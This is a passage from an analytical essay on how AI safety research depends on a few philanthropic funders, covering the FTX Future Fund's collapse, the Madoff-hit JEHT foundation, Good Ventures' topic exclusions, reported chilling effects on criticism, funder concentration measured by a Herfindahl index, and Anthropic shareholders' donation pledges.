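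There are two reasons to expect more switching than in Myers's data. Medical researchers have laboratories and years of specialised training, while a philosopher can take up a new question with little more than time to read. Myers also measured how scientists respond to an offer of extra money, and someone about to lose her income has a stronger reason to compromise.

### Foundations that Madoff's fraud destroyed

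The closest match to the Future Fund's collapse comes from December 2008, when Bernard Madoff's investment business turned out to be a fraud. Two American foundations, JEHT and Picower, were among the victims. According to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Feeling the Loss* (2009), they had together given more than $50 million a year, much of it for criminal justice, human rights and reproductive health.

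JEHT resembled the Future Fund in having no endowment of its own. Jeanne Levy-Church and her husband Kenneth funded it each year from money they had invested with Madoff. It gave $26.4 million in 2006. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Three Foundations Close After Losing Money in Alleged Ponzi Scheme* reports that it stopped making grants immediately. Its field also had few other donors. The American Prospect describes JEHT as one of only two large foundations seriously involved in criminal justice when it started in 2000.

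The exposure of some grantees is public or easy to estimate.

| Charity | Share of yearly budget lost | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Center for Reproductive Rights | 6% | Cut its budget by 5% |
| Human Rights First | just under 10% | Cut its budget by more than 20% and laid off 11 of 68 staff |
| Jewish Outreach Institute | 15% | Laid off 1 of 12 staff and froze salaries |
| Equal Justice Initiative | nearly 25% | Could not afford to pursue 53 cases |

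These figures have no comparison group, and the recession was hurting nearly every charity. Human Rights First had already cut $800,000 the week before the fraud became public, so losing the two foundations can explain at most about half of its cuts. The American Civil Liberties Union lost pledges worth about $375,000 a year and cut 36 posts, far more than that sum would have paid for. Blaming Madoff for all the layoffs would have greatly exaggerated his effect, and ignoring the fall in technology shares and cryptocurrency could similarly exaggerate FTX's.

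A funder's share of an organisation's whole budget can understate how much one programme loses when the funding stops. The Equal Justice Initiative (EJI), an Alabama charity that represents prisoners, says JEHT supplied nearly a quarter of its budget. But a promised grant would have covered 85% of its programme for people sentenced to life without parole for crimes committed at 13 or 14. The charity kept going, but most of the cases it had found for that programme had to wait. An AI safety organisation could also survive while one line of its research ended, and a study that counted only closures would miss that loss.

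Other donors helped quickly but on a small scale. Four charities shared $1.2 million from an emergency appeal. The Vera Institute of Justice, which had expected nearly $2 million from JEHT in 2009, got $200,000 from another foundation for one of its programmes. InvestmentNews' *A year later, Jewish charities still hurting from Madoff blow* described charities that had spent the year cutting staff and hoping, "often in vain", for new donors. This suggests that the emergency grants of late 2022 would have been a poor guide to where FTX's grantees would be in 2024.

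### A study that someone could run

The best available comparison is between Future Fund grantees who had received all their money by 11 November 2022 and those who were still waiting for some. The same fund chose both groups, the scandal tainted both, and both experienced ChatGPT's release. They differed mainly in when their payments were due. Large grants were more likely to be paid in instalments, so a researcher should compare grants of similar size that came through the same route.

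A researcher would start with the FTX Future Fund's archived list of grants and keep every project in the sample, even those she could not trace. The payment dates would have to come from the grantees or the bankruptcy estate. American nonprofits' tax filings give their yearly spending, and a closed project should be recorded as spending nothing rather than as missing data. For individuals, she could ask whether they were still working on the same problem two years later and how many months they had gone without pay. Publications would be a weaker measure, because they appear late and much AI safety work never reaches a journal.

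Some people who had been paid were afraid to spend the money in case it was clawed back. That would shrink the difference between the groups, so she would need to ask about it too.

Even this comparison would miss the harm to people who never took FTX's money. Coefficient Giving's staff could measure that harm using the tiers they drew up after FTX failed, but outsiders can't without those tiers. Staff could leave out anyone with FTX money and compare projects just above the new bar with those just below it, which would show how missing the bar affected otherwise similar groups.

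For Good Ventures, the October 2025 reopening may be a more useful natural experiment than the 2024 exit. If the exclusion was holding topics back, those it reopened should since have grown faster than those it left closed, such as invertebrate welfare. That comparison is weak for digital minds, which the AI boom could have helped anyway, and there is no public record of any new grants yet. Researchers could also use the method of Walsh (2025), which compared 567 nonprofits that received large gifts from the philanthropist MacKenzie Scott with similar ones that did not, though the topics Good Ventures dropped contain far fewer organisations.

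The Future Fund study would have to cover all the fund's causes to be precise enough. Suppose it traced 250 grantees, of whom 150 had received all their money and 100 had not, and that 80% of the fully paid group were still active two years later. The margin of error on the difference between the groups would be about 10 percentage points. With only the 76 early AI grants, divided in the same proportion, the margin would be nearly 20 points, so finding no difference would be weak evidence that the missing payments had no effect.

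If the field depended strongly on funders, far fewer of the unpaid grantees than the paid ones would still be active. If the two groups of 250 did equally well, and projects just below Open Philanthropy's new bar survived about as often as those just above it, that would be evidence against strong dependence, because people would have found other ways to continue. If the unpaid grantees did as well as the paid ones but projects below the bar did much worse than those above it, the field was dependent, and Open Philanthropy had rescued FTX's grantees at the expense of its own.

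## Did dependence on a few funders change what people studied or said?

A funder can influence a project's work even if the project later survives without its money. Critics have long suspected that people in AI safety agree partly because a few donors paid most of them. Four processes could produce that agreement, and an outsider who saw only the grants and published work could not easily tell them apart.

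| Process | While the funder pays | After the funder leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Selection | People who already agree with it get the grants | Each person's views stay the same, but the mix of people changes as other donors choose different ones |
| Topic switching | Researchers work on what it will pay for | They return to their old interests, or move to whatever the next donor wants |
| Silence | Grantees disagree in private but not in public | Public criticism of that funder rises quickly |
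| Adoption | Grantees come to share its beliefs | The beliefs last, because they no longer depend on the money |

A funder can make a divided field look more united than it is just by choosing whom to fund. Suppose 200 people apply for grants, and half of them expect human-level AI by 2040. A funder who also expects this supports 60 of the 100 who agree and 20 of the 100 who don't. Three-quarters of its 80 grantees then share its view, even though nobody has changed their mind.

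Funders may have chosen people who already shared their views, or people may have adopted those views after being funded. In both cases people keep the same views after the funder leaves, so only a record of what they thought before their first grant would show which happened.

In AI safety, the evidence is strongest for selection. There are many reports of silence, but no one has measured it well. There are few signs that established grantees switched topics, and there is almost no evidence on adoption.

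### Resource dependence theory

Pfeffer and Salancik's *The External Control of Organizations* (1978) developed resource dependence theory, a well-known account of how one organisation gains power over another. The theory's central idea, which came from earlier work by Richard Emerson, is that A has power over B when A controls something that B values and can't get elsewhere (Davis and Cobb, *Resource Dependence Theory*, 2009).

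A donor's power therefore depends on whether other donors would replace its grants, as well as on their size. Two groups might each get 80% of their budget from the same donor. If three other donors would happily take over the first group's grant but nobody else funds the second group's topic, the second group risks much more by disagreeing with the donor.

Two parties can also have power over each other. Davis and Cobb give the example of General Motors, which needed car bodies from Fisher Body, while Fisher needed General Motors as its main customer. Moskovitz depended on his grantees too, in that they could embarrass him, as the dispute over Chesa Boudin had shown. But he could give his money to someone else, and many of them could not find another donor as large.

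Charities have the further problem that they exist to serve one group of people but have to satisfy another group that pays, as Nonprofit Quarterly's *Financial Independence* describes. An AI safety organisation is supposed to protect the public, which neither pays for its research nor can easily judge it.

Moskovitz described his position in almost the same terms as the theory, writing that his "apparent power comes from not having alternate funding sources". He said this was true mainly of the "weird" work, because Open Philanthropy already had other donors for the rest. On this view, Good Ventures could have a lot of power over a group that built the rationality community but very little over one that several foundations wanted to support.

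The theory identifies who could apply pressure, but it doesn't show that anyone did. *More than a Metaphor* (Wry, 2013) raises the worry that the theory is little more than an "appealing metaphor". Davis and Cobb warn that much of the early evidence compared whole industries, and that a pattern among groups may not hold for the individuals in them. In 2008, for example, well over 90% of African-American voters supported Barack Obama, yet states with a larger share of African-American residents gave him a very slightly smaller share of their votes. Similarly, if fields with few donors had less disagreement than fields with many, that would not show that any particular researcher had changed her mind to please a donor.

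### What Moskovitz admitted

In June 2024 Moskovitz accepted that there was "empirically a chilling effect from my decisions". He did not work in Open Philanthropy's offices, so he based this on Habryka's account of how the staff felt. He had not intended the effect and said he would try to reduce it. Habryka offered to tell him about examples as they came up.

The admission is valuable but limited. Moskovitz was taking Habryka's word for it, so their statements aren't independent evidence, and both men were talking about Open Philanthropy's employees rather than its grantees. Moskovitz noted in the same exchange that, as far as he knew, nobody had lost a job over the changes. By his account, many of the staff still disagreed with him but could no longer use his money to act on their views.

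Habryka suspected that the opinions would change too. In a reply to lukeprog (Muehlhauser), he argued that Open Philanthropy's estimates of a grant's value would be least reliable on subjects where Good Ventures had strong opinions, because it is hard to keep disagreeing with the person who pays. Grantmakers would then be adopting the funder's opinions, but selection could have the same result. One reader of Aceso Under Glass suggested that donors who choose their grantmakers by their own taste end up with people who are good at pleasing them. Muehlhauser said his colleagues often disagreed about which grants were good enough, but we can't tell from that whether they disagreed less on the subjects Moskovitz cared about.

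Moskovitz's decision not to publish the boundaries probably widened the chilling effect. Grantees who have to guess which topics are excluded will avoid some work that the funder would have accepted.

Anonymous comments are a poor guide to how many people were afraid. One anonymous commenter claimed that Open Philanthropy's staff had been told to stop working on the dropped areas entirely rather than look for other donors, and would not reveal any sources. The commenter might have feared losing a grant or been protecting a friend. Berger replied that his staff were open to working with other donors. Moskovitz, the funder, later deleted his account, so a count of the anonymous comments in that discussion would include his.

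### Did Open Philanthropy discourage other funders?

Habryka came close to accusing Open Philanthropy of keeping alternative funders from appearing, which would be the most serious charge against a funder if its power comes from a lack of alternatives. He had worked for years on the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Lightspeed Grants, partly to make it easier for new donors to give. He said Open Philanthropy had declined to fund this work and had several times discouraged him from doing it.

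By his account, the last attempt began in about the spring of 2023, when he asked for money to build and run Lightspeed, not for money to give away. After six months of delays, he wrote, Open Philanthropy told him that it would fund only LessWrong, without ever asking how much Lightspeed would cost. He stopped most of his work on Lightspeed, largely because of this. Moskovitz said he was sorry if Open Philanthropy had dissuaded him, and accepted "a good deal of responsibility" for the time the field had lost in finding other donors.

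Another commenter thought Open Philanthropy's decision was reasonable because Jaan Tallinn, already the main donor to both programmes, was the natural person to pay for running them, and because running them on Open Philanthropy's money would have made them less independent. Habryka agreed that this was "not a crazy decision". He put more weight on the general discouragement, but his evidence for it came mostly from casual conversations with staff and people close to them, which nobody else can check.

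Open Philanthropy's other actions don't fit a plan to remain the only large funder. In 2023 it matched donations to the Long-Term Future Fund so that small projects would have a more independent place to apply. Muehlhauser wrote that his team spent a lot of time helping other philanthropists get started, and that he hoped there would one day be several AI funders as large as Good Ventures. Staff would also have discouraged Habryka from working on Lightspeed if they thought it was a poor use of his time. Whatever their motive, the field had one fewer source of money for new projects.

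### Who was afraid to speak?

People were afraid of offending funders before the Future Fund collapsed. In 2021, some academics who had written a critique of the dominant approach to existential risk reported that senior scholars had privately warned them, fearing that people would lose funding from donors such as Open Philanthropy if they criticised leading effective altruists. The academics said some of these scholars had tried to stop the paper from coming out. One reader was less alarmed and said that people who ask for reviews of a paper should expect criticism, but agreed that any attempt to stop them from writing it would be a problem.

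*Speak the truth even if your voice trembles*, published in January 2023, gives a similar account from inside the community. The writer had moved to Berkeley about half a year earlier to work on LessWrong, and kept hearing that people held back criticism because it might annoy an important funder. The writer had no survey data and thought people exaggerated the danger. But the writer was also an experienced software engineer who could easily return to industry, and acknowledged that many others would find it much harder to give up this work. Resource dependence theory would predict this difference, because a person with another way to earn a living risks less by offending a donor.

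One reader, who wrote a well-known critique of longtermism, had also thought such fears irrational. Then a longtermist organisation immediately rejected the reader's job application, explaining that the reader did not accept longtermism. The reader thought the decision was perfectly fair but no longer thought the fears were baseless. Most organisations select people who share their aims, as this one did, but anyone who heard about the rejection had a new reason to keep quiet. Selecting people this way can discourage others from speaking up even when nobody intends it to.

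If everyone stays quiet, people also can't tell whether silence is necessary, because a tolerant funder looks the same as a vengeful one. The January 2023 post pointed out that others can learn that a funder punishes accurate criticism only if someone publishes the criticism and then visibly loses the money.

Other people had not encountered the problem. In the comments on *The culture of fear in effective altruism*, one person described a group that brought substantial criticism to an organisation, got a respectful answer and saw large reforms. Another had found that people took critics seriously, and asked anyone who had experienced the chilling effect to give details. The first commenter noted that most of these examples involved private criticism of an organisation's tactics, and expected people to be much more defensive about public criticism that named them or attacked their values,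 which is also the kind that would worry a donor most.

Reluctance to criticize funders publicly might explain a disagreement in the 2024 discussion. One commenter had never seen anyone except Habryka express frustration with Moskovitz. Another replied that grantees saw Moskovitz, Good Ventures and Open Philanthropy as a single source of money. This second commenter had heard a great deal of frustration about Open Philanthropy over the years, along with a lot of praise. Such reluctance would produce many private complaints and few public ones. But the first commenter thought of Moskovitz and Open Philanthropy as quite separate, so the two may have been talking about different complaints.

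There is little survey evidence to settle the question. *How much pressure do you feel* invited people to report pressure not to express their views publicly. The form asked for their name, position, manager and organisation. Every question was optional, but anyone could read the answers, and the organiser warned that people who shared more would be easier to identify, so those with the most to lose had good reason not to reply. The questions about managers also suggest the answers would mix fear of employers with fear of funders.

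### Did people speak up when the money went?

If grantees had been keeping quiet to protect their grants, they should have become more critical once the grants were gone. People did criticise Bankman-Fried much more after November 2022, but they had also just learned that he had taken his customers' money. Someone who had said nothing in October might have been protecting a grant or might not have known what he had done.

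A funder's exit can also make people quieter. After FTX failed, its former grantees could speak freely about the Future Fund, but they depended more on Open Philanthropy. If dependence discourages criticism, they would have become more careful about criticising Open Philanthropy. The LessWrong employee heard about people's fears both before and after the collapse, but nobody measured whether those fears grew.

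Habryka is the obvious example of someone who spoke out after a withdrawal. When he publicly condemned Good Ventures' grantmaking in June 2024, LessWrong still had more than a year left on its last award from the foundation. But he risked very little, because the money was already committed and Good Ventures had ruled out giving more. He had also announced his doubts about the wider community in 2023, when he still hoped for new grants, so it is hard to argue that concern about funding had kept him quiet until then.

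Muehlhauser, posting as lukeprog, tried to show that grantees spoke freely by sharing a list of Open Philanthropy staff and grantees who had criticised leading AI companies, which a colleague had compiled from examples that were easy to find. After Habryka questioned one example, Muehlhauser agreed that two journalists on the list worked for a publication Open Philanthropy had never funded. The remaining examples show that grantees could criticise AI companies, but not whether they could safely criticise Moskovitz. Habryka's best guess was that criticising Moskovitz would hurt a group's chances of funding considerably more than criticising Open Philanthropy's staff.

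### Did anyone switch topics?

The 2024 exclusions gave some organisations a strong reason to avoid certain topics. For example, a group that gets $1 million a year from Good Ventures for AI safety research could lose that funding if it accepted $50,000 from another donor to study digital minds.

| Good Ventures' rule | If the group accepts the $50,000 | Change in its budget |
|---|---|---|
| It won't pay for work on digital minds | It keeps the $1M | +$50,000 |
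| It won't pay for groups that work on digital minds | It loses the $1M | −$950,000 |

Habryka wrote that several people at Open Philanthropy had told him the policy was closer to the stricter rule, with occasional exceptions for groups that spent little time on an excluded topic. He had also heard of organisations that got strong hints they might lose all their funding if they entered one of these areas. If so, Good Ventures could influence research it did not fund.

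The stricter rule can't have applied everywhere, because Rethink Priorities kept working on excluded topics and its global health team kept Open Philanthropy's support. Perhaps large organisations with separate teams had more freedom than small ones, or Good Ventures enforced the rule mainly in AI safety.

No AI safety group seems to have said publicly that it gave up a topic to keep Good Ventures' money. Habryka had the impression that Open Philanthropy had pushed FAR AI towards training new people and away from research that FAR AI considered more important, but he was describing someone else's organisation and gave no details. A group that dropped a topic for this reason probably wouldn't have announced it, so the lack of public examples is only weak evidence that it never happened.

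What people worked on after each withdrawal does not fit well with the idea that they had switched topics to suit funders. Digital minds researchers and Ought's staff both carried on with much the same work, and no large group of former Future Fund grantees is known to have returned to subjects they had neglected to get its funding. The fund had little time to change anyone's interests, and many of its grants paid for projects that people had proposed themselves.

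Funders' preferences may have affected new projects more than existing ones. Someone choosing what to work on can avoid an excluded topic without losing any work or leaving an abandoned project behind. If Good Ventures reduced the amount of conservative AI policy work, this is most plausibly how, though Muehlhauser thought good proposals had been scarce for years.

Some people have noticed that money tempts them. *Reflections on Anthropic and EA* reports "a bit of my spirit being corrupted" by the opportunities that came with new wealth connected with Anthropic. It says FTX taught the community to distrust growth that comes from being known for funding anything vaguely aligned with its aims, but it still predicts that the new money will do more good than harm. People rarely describe this temptation while they feel it, and most who give in to it probably don't notice.

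### Was the agreement bought?

In December 2025 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, accused funders of distorting the field's beliefs about AI. In *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, he wrote that Open Philanthropy and many effective altruists, especially in Oxford, had been wrong about when very powerful AI would arrive and how likely it was to destroy humanity. He said they had reached these views through bad reasoning, used them to decide who got money, and promoted them over saner ones. He asked readers to prove him wrong, because he felt guilty about repeating the claim in private without testing it.

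In the discussion that followed, Yudkowsky blamed the people who had selected or rewarded certain opinions more than the people who held them. If Open Philanthropy mostly selected people who already expected AI to take decades, its hiring and funding made their opinion more prominent. But if it rewarded people for saying AI would take decades, some of them may not have believed it.

Open Philanthropy chose whom to fund, as every funder must, and for a time it had so few grantmakers that one person could decide which technical ideas it considered. But it also funded people who disagreed with it. It had supported Yudkowsky's institute, and Muehlhauser said it had funded hundreds of people who disagreed with basic premises of its work, including some who doubted that AI posed a catastrophic risk. He didn't say how much money they received, which would matter more than their number.

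People also had reasons unrelated to grants for hiding their opinions. One commenter on *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* remembered a private talk in 2018 by about two people whom Open Philanthropy worked with closely or treated as senior advisers. They took seriously the possibility that powerful AI would arrive soon, but insisted on confidentiality because they feared that others would hear that AI was important, miss the warning that it was dangerous, and rush to build it. If the commenter remembers correctly, this secrecy made the view that powerful AI was far off look more common than it was.

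Yudkowsky thought effective altruists sounded less certain of disaster partly because they worried about what they could say in polite company. Muehlhauser, posting as lukeprog, replied that since 2010 his own reasoning had led him to think that building superintelligence under anything like current conditions would probably kill or disempower everyone. He was less sure once he took other people's opinions into account. He thought he differed from Yudkowsky mainly over how confident anyone can be about a technology that doesn't exist yet. If he remembered correctly, he had reached his view years before he recommended grants for Open Philanthropy, so the job wasn't the source of it.

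Much of the field's agreement could also have arisen without funders' influence, because people who read the same papers and use the same AI models often reach similar conclusions. After ChatGPT appeared, many people outside the field also began to worry about AI, and most of them had never applied to either funder.

People sometimes have good reasons to change their beliefs when funding disappears. Before FTX failed, many effective altruists discouraged one another from "earning to give", which means taking a well-paid job in order to donate. One commenter in the 2024 discussion had given this advice, but changed their mind sharply after 2022 and regretted giving it. A donation does more good when donors are scarce, so people should have changed their advice when the money disappeared. A change like this doesn't by itself show that FTX's money had biased the earlier advice.

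Budgets can't show why people stop studying a topic after a funder leaves. Suppose one funder pays for all 40 people who study a topic, and two years after it leaves only 15 are still working on it. The other 25 might have cared only about the salary, cared deeply about the topic but needed an income, or seen new evidence that convinced them the topic wasn't worth pursuing. The budgets would look the same in all three cases. Even if all 40 had stayed, that wouldn't prove their independence, because another donor with the same beliefs might have taken over the funding.

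A researcher could get better evidence by comparing what grantees wrote before their first grant with what they wrote during and after it, and by interviewing them in confidence about anything they had left out. She could also ask the same questions of people who worked on AI safety but had savings or a job elsewhere. If these people disagreed with the funders far more often than grantees with similar backgrounds did, and the grantees' earlier writing showed that they had once disagreed too, it would be reasonable to suspect that money had changed what grantees said. Nobody seems to have done this for either the Future Fund or Good Ventures.

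## How much harm would losing one funder do now?

A grantee who falls out with a funder in late 2026 has more places to apply than one did in 2022. But most of the field's money still comes from Moskovitz and Tuna, and the other funders could not easily replace it.

Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, last updated on 1 November 2026, has the most complete recent figures. Its figures for 2025 are mostly grants, while those for 2026 mix grants with targets and estimates.

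| Grantmaker | 2025 | Expected in 2026 | What the figures cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409M | $1B | Public grant lists for AI and catastrophic risks; the 2026 budget is for all catastrophic risks |
| OpenAI Foundation | none | $250M | An estimate, with no published list of AI grants |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60M | $200M | Money it directed to AI safety; a 2026 target it has since taken off its website |
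| SFF | $35M | $64M | All grants, most of them for AI risk |
| Macroscopic Ventures | $30M | $100M | All causes; the 2026 figure is a maximum |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | $15M | $40M | Estimates |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10M | $20M | AI safety research; the 2026 figure is an estimate |
| Astralis Foundation | no figure | $100M | A target |
| Lightcone Commons | none | $45M | The expected size of its first round |
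| Four smaller funds | $7M | $33M | Mostly small grants |
| Total | $566M | $1.85B | Some money counted twice |

The 2026 column is probably too high. The grants on Coefficient Giving's public lists, plus three large ones it announced elsewhere, total about $527 million by the start of November, including both years of a two-year grant to Redwood Research. In March, Coefficient Giving warned that its AI giving might not rise dramatically this year, because its staff were also spending time starting organisations that could use more money later. Funders also don't always give what they announce. The Navigation Fund once said it would give $20 million a year to AI safety, but that seems not to have happened.

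The table also leaves out most money from governments and AI companies, for which there seems to be no reliable total. Britain's AI Security Institute runs a pooled fund of more than £27 million with companies and charities. An American government programme offers universities about $1.5 million per project. Nvidia has promised British researchers computing time that it values at $250 million over five years, but nonprofits can't use that to pay salaries. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* describes a joint fund of just over $10 million, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several philanthropists set up in 2023. The fund now appears to be winding down.

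### How much of Coefficient Giving's money is Good Ventures'?

*Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025* (Berger, 2025) reports that donors other than Good Ventures supplied about 15% of the money Open Philanthropy raised or directed in 2024. In 2025 they supplied more than $200 million of just over $1 billion, or roughly 20%.

Those shares cover every cause, and the share for AI is probably smaller. Coefficient Giving, the main funder of the news site Transformer, told the site that it had raised more than $300 million from other donors for global health and wellbeing over the last few years (*Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?*). Berger also wrote that the public grants database generally left out other donors' money. If that was still true later in 2025, nearly all of the $409 million in the table came from Good Ventures.

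The outside money would therefore do little for AI safety if Good Ventures left. Berger stressed that his staff could not treat different donors' money as interchangeable. A donor who gave to fight lead poisoning, for example, has not agreed to pay for AI research.

### A measure of concentration

Economists often measure how far a few firms dominate a market with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which works equally well for funders. It is the sum of the squares of their percentage shares:

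H = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

A field with a single funder scores 10,000, and one with ten equal funders scores 1,000. Squaring the funders' shares gives large funders most of the weight. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized funders that would produce the same score, which is easier to picture.

By the estimates used earlier, Open Philanthropy accounted for $50 million in 2022, the Future Fund for $30 million, SFF for about $9 million and the LTFF for $7 million. Their shares are roughly 52%, 31%, 9% and 7%, so the index is about 3,800.

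| | 2022 | 2025 | 2026, expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total | $96M | $566M | $1.85B |
| Largest funder's share | 52% | 72% | 54% |
| Index | 3,800 | 5,400 | 3,300 |
| Equivalent number of equal funders | 2.6 | 1.8 | 3.0 |
| Money left without the largest funder | $46M | $157M | $852M |

Under the US government's 2023 merger guidelines, a market is highly concentrated if its Herfindahl-Hirschman index is above 1,800. AI safety funding is above that threshold in all three years, and its index would still be about 2,150 in 2026 if Coefficient Giving's AI grants went no higher than $527 million.

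Open Philanthropy's share may not really have risen between 2022 and 2025. The 2022 figures come from a much narrower count of AI safety grants, and a broader count would probably have given it a larger share that year too. The 2025 figure is the most reliable estimate of its current share because it relies least on targets.

The index also doesn't measure how much money the field has. If Coefficient Giving had stopped funding the field in 2025, 72% of the money would have been lost, but the score would have dropped from 5,400 to about 2,500, which looks like an improvement.

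### Could the others make up the difference?

After FTX failed, the remaining funders raised their AI safety giving by roughly a quarter. If Coefficient Giving had withdrawn in 2025 and the other funders had responded the same way, they would have added about $39 million, less than a tenth of the loss. With the larger budgets expected for 2026, a similar increase would replace about a fifth. Other donors might do more in a bigger emergency, but to restore the 2025 total they would have to give more than three and a half times what they gave that year.

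Other funders would also need people to choose the grants. The bulletin's estimates imply that Coefficient Giving employs 75 of the roughly 140 full-time staff who work on AI safety grants at these organisations. The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund has about one. Some of Coefficient Giving's staff could move to other funders, but probably not in time for grantees who needed an answer within weeks.

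Some of the remaining $852 million would disappear as well. Moskovitz joined Tallinn as a funder of SFF's main 2026 round and is paying for $29.03 million of the $63.13 million recommended in that round. He also planned to put about $5 million into the first round of Lightcone Commons. Small grants also depend partly on him. The LTFF announced in August 2026 that it was closing, after giving out only $1.2 million in 2025. The largest new source for individuals is BlueDot Impact, a training organisation that had made 1,276 grants worth $9.15 million by November. Coefficient Giving gave BlueDot $25.6 million over three years and in September transferred its own programme for career changers to BlueDot. An applicant who tries BlueDot, SFF and Coefficient Giving is therefore now asking for Moskovitz's money at all three.

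Losing any other funder would be much easier to absorb. SFF supplied 6% of the 2025 total, and Coefficient Giving could have covered that by giving 9% more. The extra money wouldn't help groups that Good Ventures refuses to fund, for which SFF may be the largest donor left.

Another partial withdrawal seems more likely than Coefficient Giving's disappearance. In 2024 Good Ventures limited its exits to less than 10% of any one focus area, and the following year it reopened some of the topics it had left. Ten percent of $409 million in grants is about $41 million, more than SFF's total giving in 2025. Groups that lost funding in a similar decision would therefore need more replacement money than in 2024.

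### Donors who could fail together

The index counts funders separately even when their wealth comes from the same source. Suppose five donors each give $20 million a year, and each has a 10% chance of stopping in a given year. The index is 2,000. If their fortunes are independent, the chance that all five stop in the same year is one in 100,000. If all five own shares in the same company and would stop only if it failed, the chance is one in ten. The average yearly loss is $10 million in both cases, but the field is far more likely to lose all its funding in the second.

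Several AI safety donors have invested in Anthropic. Tallinn led its first funding round in 2021, and Moskovitz, Eric Schmidt and Macroscopic (under an earlier name) also took part. There seems to be no public record of how much of their wealth now depends on Anthropic. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) reports that Moskovitz and Tuna moved their stake into an undisclosed nonprofit in 2025 to avoid profiting personally. If that nonprofit gives to AI safety, its grants will still depend on Anthropic's share price.

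Coefficient Giving has gone further with its newer investments. In October 2026 it announced that it and Good Ventures would by default keep no stake in the AI and biosecurity companies they invest in. The shares go to the Against Malaria Foundation, so that Coefficient Giving has no financial interest in companies its policy grants might affect.

### What Anthropic's shareholders have promised

Anthropic's IPO in November 2026 could bring far more money into philanthropy than FTX offered. *Voluntary, revocable* (Canelakes, 2026) separates the promises to donate, using TechCrunch's estimates for staff donations. The values below are for 23 November, when the shares closed at $87.64.

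| Source | Approximate value | How firm it is | When money could move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | $74B | The company has contributed the shares | No timetable |
| Staff pledges | $21B | Shares pledged through a company programme | Mostly from spring 2027 |
| Anthropic's match of staff pledges | $49B | Depends on the staff pledges | Mostly from spring 2027 |
| Founders' pledge of 80% of their shares | $118B | Not legally binding | Some after about 180 days, the rest within a year |

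The first three add up to $144 billion, and each $10 change in the share price adds or removes about $16 billion. Anthropic matches pledges from longer-serving staff three to one and those from newer staff one to one, so if one employee has a change of mind, charities could lose up to four times what that employee had pledged.

Very little of this has reached anyone. Anthropic has promised $50 million to charities around San Francisco, and the first $500,000 went to a food bank, two groups that help homeless people and a toy programme. It has also committed $200 million to research on AI and jobs, and $150 million to a fellowship that places people at nonprofits. Its $40 million for Public First Action, which campaigns for AI safeguards, was political spending. Staff could sell some shares before the flotation, and some have probably given to AI safety, but there seems to be no public total.

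Nobody knows how much will go to AI safety. One per cent of the $144 billion would be more than Coefficient Giving's 2026 budget for catastrophic risks. But staff can leave donations in donor-advised funds for years, and EconoTimes' *Anthropic Leaves Governance Open in 5% Share Fund Plan Ahead of IPO* (2026) reported in October that Anthropic had not said who would oversee the Public Benefit Fund or receive its money.

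The index would make this money look safer than it is if each donor were counted separately. Suppose 100 Anthropic employees each gave $5 million to AI safety in a year like 2026. The index would fall from 3,300 to about 2,050 if they were counted as 100 donors, but only to about 2,500 if they were counted as one source because a crash in Anthropic's shares would hit them all. Even 2,500 understates the risk, because a wider slump in AI shares could also hurt the OpenAI Foundation, which owns a large part of OpenAI.

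Unlike FTX, Anthropic sells a real product, and its employees earned their shares legally. A fall in the share price could stop future grants, but grantees would have little reason to fear having to return money already received.

### Who can take the money?

Some of the nonprofits that Anthropic's staff are most likely to support also judge the company's work. Its February 2026 safety policy recommends that outside bodies review AI companies' claims, and requires reviewers to have no financial interest in Anthropic. Karnofsky, who now works at Anthropic and led the policy's rewrite, acknowledged that the company's employees could become major donors to the nonprofits best placed to do the reviews.

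Transformer found that these nonprofits have very different rules about taking money from AI companies and their staff. METR refuses money from AI companies, their executives and anyone it works with directly on major decisions about risk. Epoch AI, which tracks progress in AI, accepts money from large AI companies. The Center for AI Safety, FAR AI and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had no published policy on gifts from these companies' employees.

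Donors can create a conflict of interest without demanding anything. Anthropic employees who believe the company makes AI safer will tend to support research that helps it and pass over groups that want to stop it, such as PauseAI. Critics saw the same selection effect in Open Philanthropy's grants. These employees have a further conflict because their wealth depends on a company whose risks their grants are meant to reduce.

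The more money tied to AI companies a group refuses, the more it depends on Coefficient Giving. A group that turned down both the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's staff would be left with funders expected to give $1.6 billion in 2026, 62% of it from Coefficient Giving. Astralis offers a partial alternative, because it accepts nothing from major AI companies or their employees and says no single donor dominates its funding.

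### The shares FTX used to own

FTX's $500 million investment in Anthropic has led some people to imagine how rich the Future Fund would be today. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* reports that the bankruptcy estate sold a stake of roughly 8% in 2024 for $884 million, but that price seems to cover only the first of two sales. Press reports from that year put the second at about $450 million, for a total of around $1.3 billion.

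Anthropic was worth about $1.5 trillion when it went public. FTX's 8% stake would be $120 billion at that valuation, about 8,000 times the roughly $15 million in AI safety grants that the Future Fund promised and never paid. The $120 billion is a bad estimate of what the field lost, even before allowing for the new shares Anthropic has issued since 2021, which would have shrunk FTX's percentage.

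The unpaid grants, and the further grants that people could reasonably have expected over the next year or two, are a much better measure of the loss than the investment's value in 2026. The investment was never the Future Fund's endowment, and FTX had used its customers' money, so those customers had a better claim to the profit than any charity did. For AI safety to benefit, Bankman-Fried would also have had to keep the shares for five years and then choose to spend the proceeds on it. Even then, the money would have come too late for a researcher who needed a salary in December 2022.

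### Reserves, notice and longer grants

Grantees can protect themselves in several ways, but some work only if the departing funder is still solvent. Suppose a group spends $250,000 a month and gets $175,000 (70%) of that from one funder. The table shows how long it could keep spending at that rate after losing that funder if its other donors stayed.

| Protection | The funder changes its mind | The funder goes bankrupt |
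|---|---|---|
| None | 0 months | 0 months |
| $1.5M in reserve | 8.6 months | 8.6 months, unless there is a clawback |
| A promise of a year's notice | 12 months | 0 months |
| A three-year grant, paid yearly, halfway through | 18 months | 6 months |

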